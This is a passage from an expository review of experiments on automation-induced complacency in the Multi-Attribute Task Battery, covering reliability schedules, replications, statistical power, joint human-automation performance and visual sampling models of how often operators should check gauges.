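Within the constant group, people whose automation missed two malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from people whose automation missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. Automation that missed seven left nearly half of the malfunctions uncorrected, and participants who noticed this had good reason to watch the gauges closely.

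*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a progress report on the Navy research that included the experiment, also reports that monitoring was worse at both constant levels of reliability than when reliability varied. However, it defines reliability as the percentage of automation transitions that were unsuccessful, so a higher figure would be worse. The experiment defined it the opposite way, as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected.

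The comparison between high and low reliability was much weaker than the one between constant and variable. If the 24 participants were divided equally, it had only six people in each group. If detection rates differ between people with a standard deviation of, say, 20 percentage points, two groups of six would have to differ by about 26 points for the result to be significant. The study therefore found no very large effect of the level of reliability, but it could have missed a smaller one.

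The small number of failures per block made the problem worse. With two failures, a participant can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent. Someone with an even chance of detecting each failure would score 0 in a quarter of the blocks, 50 in half and 100 in the remaining quarter. Their scores would vary widely from block to block even though their monitoring never changed.

For the same person, chance alone would spread the block scores with the following standard deviations:

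| Failures in the block | Possible scores | Spread due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 50 or 100 percent | 35 percentage points |
| 7 | Steps of about 14 percentage points | 19 percentage points |
| 16 | Steps of 6.25 percentage points | 12.5 percentage points |

These figures come from the formula √[d(1 − d)/n], where d is the chance of detecting a failure and n is the number of failures. Pooling all ten blocks gives a participant at high reliability 20 failures and reduces the spread to 11 points, but it also hides any change over time, which the researchers wanted to see.

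Adding failures would require either a very different monitoring task or much longer blocks. To have seven failures in a ten-minute block at 87.5 percent reliability, the script would need 56 malfunctions, or one about every 11 seconds. A gauge would then be out of range for up to 44 percent of the time, compared with at most 13 percent in the original high-reliability blocks. Keeping the original rate of malfunctions would require blocks of 35 minutes. The remaining choice is to test more people and analyse the number of hits and misses directly, with a statistical model that gives a score based on two failures less weight than one based on seven. The shortage of failures was most extreme in Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, which had a single failure that each person either caught or missed.

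The researchers also found no effect of reliability, and argued from this that more frequent failures did not explain why the variable group did better. Their schedules support that argument better than the weak comparison of six people with six, because the two groups had the same mix of failures in every block. But the published graph averages the two variable schedules, so it can't show whether people with variable automation detected more failures in both kinds of block or mainly in the blocks where failures were frequent.

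### After the automation stopped

In the last two blocks, the computer corrected none of the 16 malfunctions in time to help, so participants had to find them all themselves. Those used to high reliability now faced eight times as many failures as before. The constant group's detection improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

Some improvement was likely even without a change in attitude. A participant who looks at the gauges only occasionally is far more likely to see something wrong when there are 16 failures than when there are two. They may also notice that the red light no longer comes on. From either sign, they would know that the automation had stopped working properly.

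It is less clear why the constant group didn't recover fully. One explanation, premature cognitive commitment, is that participants kept their old opinion of the automation, or the habits that went with it, after it had stopped working. But the variable group had also practiced finding faults more. Each participant had 45 failures before the shut-off, so someone who detected 80 percent would have found 36, and someone who detected a third would have found 15. The constant group had detected faults well during manual practice, which makes a simple lack of skill less likely. Still, that practice lasted only ten minutes, and in Arnegard's study people kept improving on the gauges for about three hours.

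More manual practice before the experiment would help to separate these explanations. If participants first practised all three tasks until their gauge scores levelled off, and a group still recovered poorly after the shut-off, lack of skill would be an unlikely cause. Adding a group that did the gauges by hand for all 12 blocks would also show how well people can monitor them at the end of two hours without automation.

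### When the gauges were the only task

The 1993 paper covered two experiments with 40 people in total. If the first was the 24-person experiment from the 1992 report, the second had 16. In the second, participants had no tracking or fuel task and only supervised the automated gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was now "very efficient" and that whether reliability was constant or variable made no difference.

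The result agrees with the air traffic study and helps explain why that study found so little harm. In the second experiment, people watching the gauges alone also did very well, which suggests that the competing tasks made a larger difference than the time limits. Without that experiment, the time limits would have been a simpler explanation. The air traffic students had 90 seconds to find a conflict, so someone who checked the screen every 30 seconds would have caught every one. The same person would catch only a third of the gauge failures within ten seconds.

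Removing the tracking and fuel tasks reduced the workload, but it also removed the instruction to concentrate on those tasks and let participants keep their eyes on the gauges. An experiment with three groups could separate these effects. The first group would have only the gauges, the second would have all three tasks with instructions to put the gauges first, and the third would have all three tasks with the original instructions. If the second group monitored the gauges as well as the first, the problem would lie more in participants' priorities than in their capacity.

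It is also hard to conclude that the automation's consistency doesn't matter when people have only one task, because if nearly everyone detects nearly every failure, one group can't do much better than another. To test whether constant reliability affects people who only monitor, researchers would have to make the faults harder to notice, for example by shifting the pointer less.

Given the single-task result, an adaptation of the design in which participants only supervise the gauges will probably find good monitoring, whatever the automation's reliability. Dropping the fuel task to shorten the training could have some of the same effect, since the students in the baseline study still detected gauge faults well when they had only one other task.

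### What the operator and the automation catch together

A missed failure matters less if the automation rarely leaves one. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore also looked at the combined performance of the person and the computer. The share of malfunctions that the two catch together is

joint performance = r + (1 − r)d

where r is the automation's reliability and d is the operator's detection rate for the failures it leaves. The automation catches the share r by itself. It leaves the share 1 − r, and the operator catches a fraction d of that.

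Suppose the operator detects half of the failures. At a reliability of 87.5 percent, the automation corrects 14 of the 16 malfunctions and the operator finds one of the other two. Together they catch 15 of 16, or 93.75 percent. At 56.25 percent, the automation corrects nine and the operator finds an average of 3.5 of the other seven, which makes 12.5 of 16, or 78.1 percent. The table gives the joint performance for other detection rates:

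| Operator's detection rate | Reliability 87.5% | Reliability 56.25% | Automation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90.6% | 67.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 78.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Poor monitoring is hard to notice when automation is reliable. If the operator's detection rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, joint performance at high reliability drops by less than four percentage points, which a supervisor who looked only at the overall result might miss. When the automation stops, the same fall in detection lowers joint performance by 30 points. The researchers made a similar point about much better automation, at least 99 percent reliable. At 99 percent, an operator who detects half of the failures leaves only one malfunction in 200 uncorrected, but after a complete breakdown the operator leaves one in two.

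The formula also helps to judge a design recommendation based on the experiment. In the 1992 report, joint performance was better with variable than with constant reliability, especially after the shut-off. From this, Morrison drew the guideline that varying the rate of significant events may improve monitoring and the performance of the whole system. That is true of the groups as tested, because the constant group included people whose automation had low reliability. But an engineer who already has automation with 87.5 percent reliability would lower its average reliability to about 72 percent by alternating it with a 56.25 percent setting.

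Over two blocks with 32 malfunctions, the alternating automation corrects 14 in the first and nine in the second, leaving nine for the operator. An operator who detects 80 percent of those finds 7.2 on average, so together they catch 30.2 of the 32, or 94.4 percent. The constant automation corrects 28 and leaves four, of which its operator has to find only 2.2, or 55 percent, to match that. If constant reliability reduces the operator's detection rate to one third, the alternating system's combined rate is higher by less than three percentage points. If it reduces the detection rate only to 60 percent, the constant system does slightly better, at 95 percent.

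So making the automation deliberately worse gains little while it is working, and can do harm. It helps when the automation stops, because joint performance then equals the operator's own detection rate. In the example with 60 percent detection under constant reliability, alternating reliability loses about 0.6 points in normal operation and gains 20 points during a breakdown, assuming that both operators keep detecting at the same rates as before. It would catch more malfunctions overall only if the automation were not working for more than about 3 percent of the time.

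## Varying the failure rate, the display and the training

The 1993 study had only six people at each constant level of reliability, too few to show whether people miss more failures when failures are rarer. Researchers tested this in later studies, and in others they tested whether moving the gauges or training people differently would help.

### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman reduced the number of automation failures to one per 30-minute session, either early or late. They tested 36 people in three groups. One group did tracking, fuel management and system monitoring together, one did only the system monitoring, and one did a simpler visual monitoring task. If malfunctions had occurred at the 1993 design's rate of 48 in 30 minutes, a single failure would mean a reliability of 97.9 percent.

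| Group | Detected under manual control | Detected under automation |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 83% | 58% |
| System monitoring alone | 100% | 88% |
| Simple task | 83% | 42% |

People with three tasks missed more faults when a computer was supposed to be handling them, and people who had only the gauges to watch did well. Both findings agree with the 1993 results. The group given the simple task, however, had nothing else to do and still had the lowest detection rate under automation, so having a single task doesn't guarantee good monitoring.

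In the three-task and simple-task groups, more people caught a failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than when it came in the last ten. The group that had only the gauges caught early and late failures equally well. The decline in the simple-task group looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement. The gauges-only group may have avoided one because four jittering pointers and a computer that kept correcting them gave people enough to look at, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

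If a researcher puts the only failure at the end of the session, a low detection rate will reflect both the automation and the time on watch. Molloy and Parasuraman could separate the two effects because they put the failure early in some sessions and late in others.

### How much one or two failures per person can tell

The percentages in the table rest on very few observations. If each group had 12 people and each person had two automated sessions, there were 24 failures per group, and people caught 14, 21 and 10 of them. The standard error of such a rate is

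SE = √[ p(1 − p) / (Nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ]

where p is the detection rate, N the number of people, k the number of failures each person faces, and ρ the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0, the second failure tells the researcher as much as the first. If ρ is 1, each person catches either everything or nothing, and the second failure adds no information.

For 14 out of 24, the standard error is 10 percentage points when ρ is 0 and 14 when it is 1. A 95 percent confidence interval suited to small samples runs from 39 to 76 percent in the first case and from 32 to 81 in the second. The manual rate of 83 percent lies outside both, so the drop under automation is probably real, but it could be anything from a few points to about 50. (This treats the manual rate as exact, which it isn't.)

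Comparisons between groups are even less secure. The three-task group caught 58 percent of the failures and the monitoring-only group caught 88 percent. If all 48 observations are independent, the chi-square statistic is 5.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If each person's two results always agree, there are effectively only 24 observations and the statistic falls to 2.6, which is too low to be significant.

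The comparison of early and late failures uses only one result per person from each period, and only people who catch one failure and miss the other affect the test. Even if all of them caught the early failure and missed the late one, a two-sided test would need six such people, half of a group of 12, to reach significance (2 × ½⁶ = 0.03).

A researcher can use the same formula to plan a study. Suppose the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 83 to 58 percent between two separate groups, and guesses that ρ is 0.3. The last two columns give the time needed to fit in the failures if a malfunction occurs every 37.5 seconds, as in 1993.

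| Failures per person | People needed per group | Time at 87.5% reliability | Time at 98% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 2 | 32 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 7 | 20 | 35 minutes | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| 20 | 17 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours 25 minutes |

Increasing the number of failures from one to seven cuts the number of people needed by more than half. Increasing it from seven to 20 reduces the number needed by only three per group, and even an unlimited number of failures would still require 15 per group, because people differ from one another however precisely each is measured.

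The best number of failures per person therefore depends on the reliability. If each person also needs an hour of training, the option in the table that takes the least time at 87.5 percent reliability is seven failures per person, with about 32 hours of testing per group. At 98 percent, it is two failures per person, with about 65 hours. The five-minute session in the first row is included only to show the arithmetic, because the effect of constant automation took longer than five minutes to appear.

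### The Toronto replication

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the 1993 experiment as exactly as they could and added an eye tracker. Their paper is in Vincenzi's conference volume *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). They used the same two reliability levels and four schedules, and again tested 24 people, six on each schedule. Participants had ten minutes of training and then four 30-minute sessions.

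One of the main results held up. People whose automation was always 87.5 percent reliable caught fewer failures than people on any other schedule. This was not just because they had fewer failures to find, since people on the variable schedules still did significantly better when Bagheri and Jamieson looked only at blocks in which the automation missed two malfunctions.

The Toronto study did not reproduce the other 1993 result, that people with constant automation did badly even when it was only 56.25 percent reliable. In Toronto, people with constant low reliability did about as well as those on the variable schedules, and significantly better than those with constant high reliability. But they caught slightly fewer failures than the variable groups in 11 of the 12 blocks, so constant reliability may have a small effect that a study with six people per group was too small to establish.

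The Toronto result suggests that a long run of good performance is the main reason people stop checking automation. People on a variable schedule never had more than ten minutes of good automation before it got worse again. If people stopped checking because they formed a fixed opinion of automation that never changes, they should also stop when it is consistently poor.

Bagheri and Jamieson suspected a difference in procedure, since they could not find every detail of the original. The difference may lie in the instructions. Participants in the 1992 report were told to focus on tracking and fuel, while Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important. Someone who gives the gauges equal priority and sees seven uncorrected faults in ten minutes has good reason to keep checking them. The Toronto study also left out the final shut-off, but that can't explain a difference in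 the earlier blocks.

Eye tracking showed that participants whose automation had constant high reliability left the longest gaps between looks at the gauges, and longer gaps were associated with lower detection (a correlation of −0.57). In 1993, Parasuraman's group had watched participants on video and seen no systematic difference in where they looked. In the Toronto study, the constant high reliability group's gaps grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards those of the other groups, so a 30-minute experiment would have ended when the groups differed most.

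The original laboratory had also repeated part of the result. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) again found that people monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant and well when it varied. But the constant automation was always 87.5 percent reliable, so the study can't show whether constancy or high reliability caused the poor monitoring.

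### Does more reliable automation make people miss more?

Most of the other evidence agrees with the Toronto results. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey compared the most reliability levels of any study using the battery in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (2014). They gave 65 students in Berlin the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks for three ten-minute blocks, using a modified copy of AF-MATB. Thirteen students monitored the gauges by hand, and the other 52 had an alarm that detected 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent of the malfunctions.

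The alarm did less than the automation used in 1993. It turned on a red light above the gauges, but students still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key. Every alarm was genuine, so students had no reason to ignore one. They were told that all three tasks had equal priority and that the alarm wasn't perfect, but not how reliable it was.

Onnasch and colleagues scored the student and the alarm together. The manual group detected 73 percent of the malfunctions, and the four groups with alarms detected 91 to 96 percent, with no significant differences among the four. The researchers concluded that the students had adapted to their alarms very effectively.

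Their scores also give an estimate of how often the students found faults that the alarm missed. If the students dealt with every fault the alarm announced, the share of unannounced faults they found is (J − r) / (1 − r), where r is the alarm's reliability and J is the joint score.

| Alarm reliability | Unannounced faults per student | Joint score | Estimated share of unannounced faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
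| 68.75% | 15 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 12 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 95.8% | 33% |

By this calculation, students with the two poorer alarms found nearly as large a share of the unannounced faults as people with no alarm did, and students with the best alarm found a third. The joint score does not show this decline because the best alarm missed so few faults. The one-third figure is uncertain because it is based on 39 faults. If students had overlooked just one in a hundred of the announced faults, it would rise from 33 to 48 percent, but the overall decline would remain.

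The students' eye movements showed a similar pattern. Those with either of the two best alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Those with the 68.75 percent alarm looked at the gauges more and more, until they behaved much like the manual group. They did the extra looking while no alarm was on, when a person has to find what the alarm has missed.

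It may have worsened tracking in the group with the worst alarm. That group's tracking error rose from 118 in the first block to 127 in the third, while every other group improved. But all five groups ended between 125 and 130, and the group with the worst alarm had begun with by far the best tracking after only ten minutes of practice, so part of its decline may be due to a lucky start.

In Berlin, even the least reliable alarm, at 68.75 percent, raised joint detection by more than 17 points and left tracking no worse than in the manual group. Onnasch and colleagues had expected it to be worse than no alarm, because Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of 22 studies had found that automation below about 70 percent reliability did more harm than good. One reason for the difference may be that the review included automation that gives false alarms, which teach people to ignore it.

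The effect of reliability is less clear when one person supervises several automated displays at once. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports on 96 people who each watched displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. Their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability, and they spread their attention about equally over the displays. The study used a different simulation from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, and participants may not have worked out which displays were more reliable. An experimenter who wants a reliability effect should therefore be wary of showing one person all the levels at once.

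### Near-perfect automation and long experience

Reliabilities of 87.5 or 93.75 percent are still low for equipment that people's lives depend on. According to Onnasch and colleagues, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested reliabilities of 87, 98 and 99.7 percent in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, and participants worked for three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

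Writers on the battery often cite this work, but it doesn't seem to have used the battery in its standard form. Bailey and Scerbo describe a manually controlled flight task and several simulated aircraft displays that differed in how hard they were to monitor, and they don't mention a fuel task. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did use the familiar combination of tasks in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, where participants monitored automation of high or low reliability alongside tracking and resource management.

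People with more reliable systems trusted them more, but caught a smaller share of the failures and took longer over those they did catch. People also missed many more failures when the display required more thinking. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which describes closely matching experiments, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often monitored worse overall.

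Sources differ on whether experience affects monitoring. Onnasch and colleagues write that time on task made no difference in Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 study, but Bailey and Scerbo report that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. Bailey specifies that it kept declining for the highly reliable systems. The researchers' own account should take precedence. It is also what one would expect, since a person who has seen hundreds of correct responses and hardly any failures has little reason to check.

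Repeating this in the battery would take a long time. At 99.7 percent reliability, the automation fails to correct about one malfunction in 333. At the 1993 rate of one malfunction every 37.5 seconds, that is one failure every three and a half hours. Fitting one failure into a 100-minute session would require a malfunction every 18 seconds. Seeing the computer correct faults that often would remind people to look at the gauges, so the faster script might not produce the same neglect.

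### Putting the gauges in the centre

In the 1993 layout, the automated gauges were in a corner and the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen, so participants might have missed failures simply because the gauges were out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the centre.

Twelve people without pilot training did tracking and fuel management by hand for four 30-minute sessions over two days. Six had automation that was always 87.5 percent reliable, and the other six had automation whose reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

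With the new position, people still monitored poorly when the automation was constant and well when it was variable. There was no sign that participants had traded accuracy for speed or neglected one task for another.

Singh and colleagues concluded that placing the gauges in the centre can't prevent monitoring failures. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that position makes no difference. All 12 people had the gauges in the centre, so the corner position can only be compared using different people from earlier experiments. With six people on each schedule, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or even 20 percentage points.

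It is plausible that the benefit is small, though. A gauge that has shifted by a couple of units looks much like one that hasn't, so a participant has to look straight at it to notice the shift. Someone steering a target elsewhere on the screen isn't looking straight at the gauges, whether they are in the middle or at the edge.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes a related test in which 11 qualified pilots did tracking, system monitoring and a targeting task. When the computer took over the targeting, the targeting display moved close to the monitoring display, far from it, or to a neutral position. Automation made the pilots' tracking more accurate and their responses faster, but moving the display nearby did not give the expected advantage. The experiment measured how much the automation helped with the other tasks, not whether pilots would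 notice it failing.

Adding a cue may help people detect failures more than moving a window does, provided that the cue doesn't fail along with the automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) covers two aids in simulated air traffic control, one that highlighted aircraft that might conflict and one that was more advanced. The highlighting could help people when only the advanced aid failed. When both failed, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. In the 1993 design, the red light and the correction come from the same detector, so they always fail together. A researcher could separate them by having the light come on for some of the faults that the computer doesn't correct, but the experiment would then partly test how people respond to a light.

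### What training can mean

Training could improve monitoring in at least two ways. Practice on tracking and fuel makes those tasks easier, which should leave more time for the gauges. Practice with the automation teaches people how often it fails, but this can also make monitoring worse, since an hour with very reliable automation mostly teaches people that they don't need to check it.

Indramani Singh, who had worked on the original experiments, continued this research in India. In one study there, 120 people without pilot training practised all the tasks by hand for ten minutes. They then had either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation of low, moderate or high reliability, followed by two test sessions of three blocks. With 40 people at each level of reliability, if the groups were equal, the study had a far better chance of detecting an effect of reliability than the 1993 comparison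 of six people with six others. It found that consistently high reliability increased complacency.

The design doesn't separate the effects of training from those of time spent with the automation. People in the 60-minute condition got twice as much practice at combining the tasks, but also spent twice as long with the automation. If the two effects cancel out, training will seem to do nothing. A researcher could separate them by giving everyone the same total time and varying how much of it is manual.

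Onnasch and colleagues list a 2005 study from Singh's group, along with the 1993 and 1997 experiments, among those suggesting that people adjust their monitoring to reliability almost perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with the 1997 paper, which describes monitoring under constant reliability as inefficient. The same experiment can show both adjustment under variable reliability and neglect under constant reliability, so a reviewer can cite it for either.

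In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners show complacency and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

Explaining the automation may work better than practising with it. In another paper from 2004, on reliability that depends on context, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people were more likely to miss failures of reliable automation when nobody had explained its behaviour. Onnasch and colleagues cite several studies in which a single automation failure changed people's trust and behaviour. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether to include a failure in training. Including one teaches participants what a failure looks like, but the first failure of the experiment is then no longer a surprise. Without one, a participant who misses the first failure may not have known what to look for.

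### Recent studies with automation that announces its failures or hardly has any

Researchers still vary reliability in the battery, but some have recently used it to study a different question. In *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), 45 people completed five six-minute OpenMATB scenarios, ranging from fully manual to fully automated, with automation that was 50, 70 or 99 percent reliable. Tracking was more accurate when the automation was more reliable and did more of the work, and people tended to prefer less automation when it kept failing.

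Only the automation of the tracking task failed, and an indicator on the screen showed when it did, so participants didn't have to detect failures themselves. The main score was tracking error, which falls when the computer steers more of the time, even if the person does nothing. The study shows how much reliable automation helps and something about how much of it people want, but not whether they would have noticed a failure without the indicator.

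Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, modified MATB-II so that a computer could do each task with almost no failures. They compared three programs for deciding which task to automate and when. One followed fixed rules, another had learned from recordings of earlier participants, and the third kept learning during the session. Nineteen people each took part in two sessions of 52.5 minutes.

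Of the gauge and light faults, 16 percent went uncorrected with the program that had learned from recordings, 19 percent with the rules and 27 percent with the program that kept learning. The automation hardly ever missed a fault, so nearly all of the uncorrected faults must have occurred while the person was monitoring by hand. This makes the figures different from the miss rates in studies of automation failures. The program that had learned from recordings took over the gauges least often, so its advantage presumably came from relieving people of other work at the right moments.

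Both studies measure assistance rather than monitoring. A reader can tell the two kinds of study apart by checking what participants had to do when the automation failed. If the screen announced the failure, or if the automation almost never failed, the results are not evidence of whether people watch the automation, even if the paper uses the word "reliability" prominently.

### What each choice costs

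Testing each person on a single failure takes many people, but it shows how they respond to a first failure, before they have learned that the automation fails, and no statistical model can replace that information. A compromise is to give each person one early failure and one late one, in different orders for different people, and to analyse the first separately.

Sessions should last at least 20 to 30 minutes, because the difference between constant and variable automation takes time to develop. Longer sessions show whether people recover, as they began to in Toronto, but people may then also miss failures because they are tired. Onnasch and colleagues suspected that their half-hour sessions were too short to reveal the strain of compensating for a poor alarm. Matching the length of Bailey and Scerbo's experiments would take five hours per person, not counting training, and few laboratories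 can do that with a hundred people.

A manual baseline is worth the effort because people miss faults even without automation, and their detection rate varies between laboratories. Molloy and Parasuraman's three-task group detected 83 percent of the faults manually, and the Berlin group detected 73 percent. A detection rate of 58 percent under automation is 25 points below the first group's baseline and 15 points below the second's.

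Researchers can build this manual baseline in two ways. Usually, participants handle all 16 malfunctions in a block themselves, which shows what the automation replaces. But they then get eight times as many signals as someone whose automation misses two, and it is easier to stay alert for frequent signals. The alternative is to present only the two faults that the automation would miss. If people miss as many of those by hand as they do with automation, the rarity of the faults is the cause. Researchers who can run only one baseline should use the first to measure the benefit of automation or the second to find out why people miss faults.

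The single-task control, in which people only supervise the automated gauges, shows that they can see the faults and understand the keys. Ten minutes of it at the end of each person's session would be enough to check that the faults are visible. A separate single-task group is needed only to show that the other tasks cause the misses, and that group should work for as long as the people doing all the tasks.

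Performance also varies from person to person. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) summarises an experiment in which 40 students did the monitoring, fuel and tracking tasks in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about tendency to complacency did worse on both monitoring and tracking. If six of 12 participants are high scorers and the researcher randomly splits the 12 into two equal groups, there is a 57 percent chance that one group will get at least four of the six. Giving the questionnaire beforehand and using the scores to balance the groups takes a few minutes per person.

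Under the assumptions above, a study at 87.5 percent reliability with seven failures per person and three groups of 20 (automated, manual and single-task) would take 95 hours of participants' time, including an hour of training each. A study at 98 percent reliability, with two failures per person and three groups of 32, would take 196 hours. Leaving out the single-task group would save a third of the time, but a reader could then object that participants missed the failures because they were hard to see.

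## Whether a missed failure shows complacency

Even if every participant can see the faults, missing one doesn't prove that a participant monitored badly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, and Moray repeated it in 2003. The gauges share the screen with other tasks, so even someone monitoring well has to look away from them, and a ten-second fault can start and end before they look back. In their view, complacency means looking too seldom, so to demonstrate it a researcher has to work out how often someone monitoring well would look and show that the participant looked less often.

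Moray called a person complacent if they look less often than is optimal, "eutectic" if they look as often as is optimal, and sceptical if they look more often. A sceptical person's extra looks take time from the other tasks. All three terms describe how often a person looks, which a researcher can't infer from missed failures alone, because a eutectic monitor can miss a failure and a complacent one can catch it by luck.

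Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" unfair because it blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection. Investigators often use the word. The same article reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification in a British review of accidents and incidents among railway track workers, appearing in 75 percent of cases.

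### Where a standard could come from

The idea of calculating how often people should look at an instrument is older than the battery, and Langley paid for some of the early work. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from the fact that the eyes can see fine detail in only one place at a time, so someone watching several instruments has to sample them in turn. Their theory covers how often a person looks at each instrument, how long each look lasts and where the eyes go next.

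The rate of looking comes from the sampling theorem used in communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of f cycles a second, an observer who reads the signal at least 2f times a second has, roughly speaking, enough readings to reconstruct it. Observers therefore need to look more often at instruments that change quickly. The experiments in the 1966 report strongly supported this simple theory, but it is only an approximation, since people also look more at dials that are conspicuous or easy for their eyes to reach.

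Senders and colleagues added two ideas that they had not yet tested. One was that a person's last reading of an instrument affects when they next look at it, so they return sooner to a needle that was close to its limit. The other was that instruments compete for attention like customers waiting for a single clerk, so if two need attention at once, one has to wait. A careful participant can therefore miss a gauge fault, because ten seconds may pass while they deal with a pump failure.

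### How many looks four gauges need

In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment with a single failure, the pointers of the four gauges fluctuated at 0.244, 0.128, 0.294 and 0.159 hertz. Doubling each frequency gives the number of looks each gauge needs:

| Gauge frequency | Looks a second | One look every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.244 Hz | 0.488 | 2.0 seconds |
| 0.128 Hz | 0.256 | 3.9 seconds |
| 0.294 Hz | 0.588 | 1.7 seconds |
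| 0.159 Hz | 0.318 | 3.1 seconds |
| All four | 1.65 | 0.6 seconds |

If each look lasts half a second, the participant spends 83 percent of the time on the gauges, leaving 17 percent for tracking and fuel. Looks of a full second would take more time than the participant has. By this standard, nobody could monitor the gauges properly while doing anything else, so every miss would be excusable.

The calculation assumes that each frequency is the highest in that pointer's movement, that looks are evenly spaced, and that each look takes in only one gauge. These assumptions are reasonable approximations. The calculation also assumes that the participant wants to follow every movement of every pointer, which is false. The participant can ignore the normal jitter and only needs to notice whether a pointer has shifted, and a shifted pointer stays shifted for ten seconds unless they correct it.

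Looking at each gauge once every ten seconds is enough for that, if the participant immediately recognises a fault and presses the key. For four gauges, that is 0.4 looks a second, about a quarter of the earlier figure. A participant who can take in all four gauges in one look needs only one look every ten seconds.

The theorem can mislead badly when applied to the tracking task, because it accounts for how fast something changes but not for how much it matters or whether the participant has to steer it. In the 1992 version of the task, the fastest wave pushing the target had a frequency of 0.064 hertz, so under the theorem a participant should look at the target 0.128 times a second, or about once every eight seconds. A participant who followed the theorem would look at the gauges 13 times as often as at the target.

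Even at a rate that ought to be sufficient, irregular looking produces misses. Suppose a participant looks at the gauges every T seconds on average, but at random moments. If each look reveals any fault that is present, their chance of catching a fault that lasts L seconds is

detection rate = 1 − e^(−L/T)

With a ten-second limit, a participant who looks at exact ten-second intervals catches every failure, but one who looks at random times, ten seconds apart on average, catches only 63 percent. If the random looks are 4.3 seconds apart on average, the participant catches 90 percent. In an experiment with one failure per person, about one in ten such participants would miss it, and in a group of 12 there is a 71 percent chance that at least one would. Real participants' timing is probably somewhere between regular and random, so a few misses are to be expected even from people who monitor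 well.

### Obedience to the instructions

How often a person should check the automation also depends on how much each task matters. In the original experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the automated gauges, so participants who looked at the gauges less often were following instructions.

This instruction complicates comparisons between manual practice and later performance with automation. The tasks had equal priority during practice, and the researchers changed the priorities when they introduced the automation. If someone detected most faults in practice and far fewer afterwards, the automation, the new instruction, or both may have been responsible. To separate these effects, a manual control group would need the same instruction to focus on tracking and fuel.

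Obedience alone can't explain the difference between constant and variable automation, since both groups received the same instructions and the variable group still monitored well. But the instructions may have contributed. Being told to concentrate on other tasks could have made everyone look at the gauges less at the start, and then only people whose automation became visibly worse would have had a reason to look more. If so, the gap between the groups would shrink under instructions that gave the gauges equal priority.

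In the Toronto and Berlin studies, which gave all three tasks equal priority, people with very reliable automation still seem to have missed more of its failures, so the effect does not require an instruction to look elsewhere. But such an instruction may explain why people with consistently poor automation monitored badly in the original experiment and well in Toronto.

A direct test would give each set of instructions to half the participants and compare constant with variable reliability within each half. Paying participants would make the priorities even clearer. If they earn a fixed sum for each failure they catch and lose a fixed sum for each second the target spends outside the box, they know what a look at the gauges is worth, and the researcher can calculate how often they should look.

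### An optimum for the whole battery

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, who ran the Toronto replication, also tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a chapter in IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). They treated each task's window as one place to look and assumed that a beginner needs a second per look, though experienced operators can manage with half a second.

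They then gave each task a cost between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the participant misses. For tracking, it is the share of time the target spends outside the box, and for fuel, the share of time the level is out of range. If x, y and z are the looks a second at the gauges, the target and the tanks, the best strategy is the one that minimises

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1

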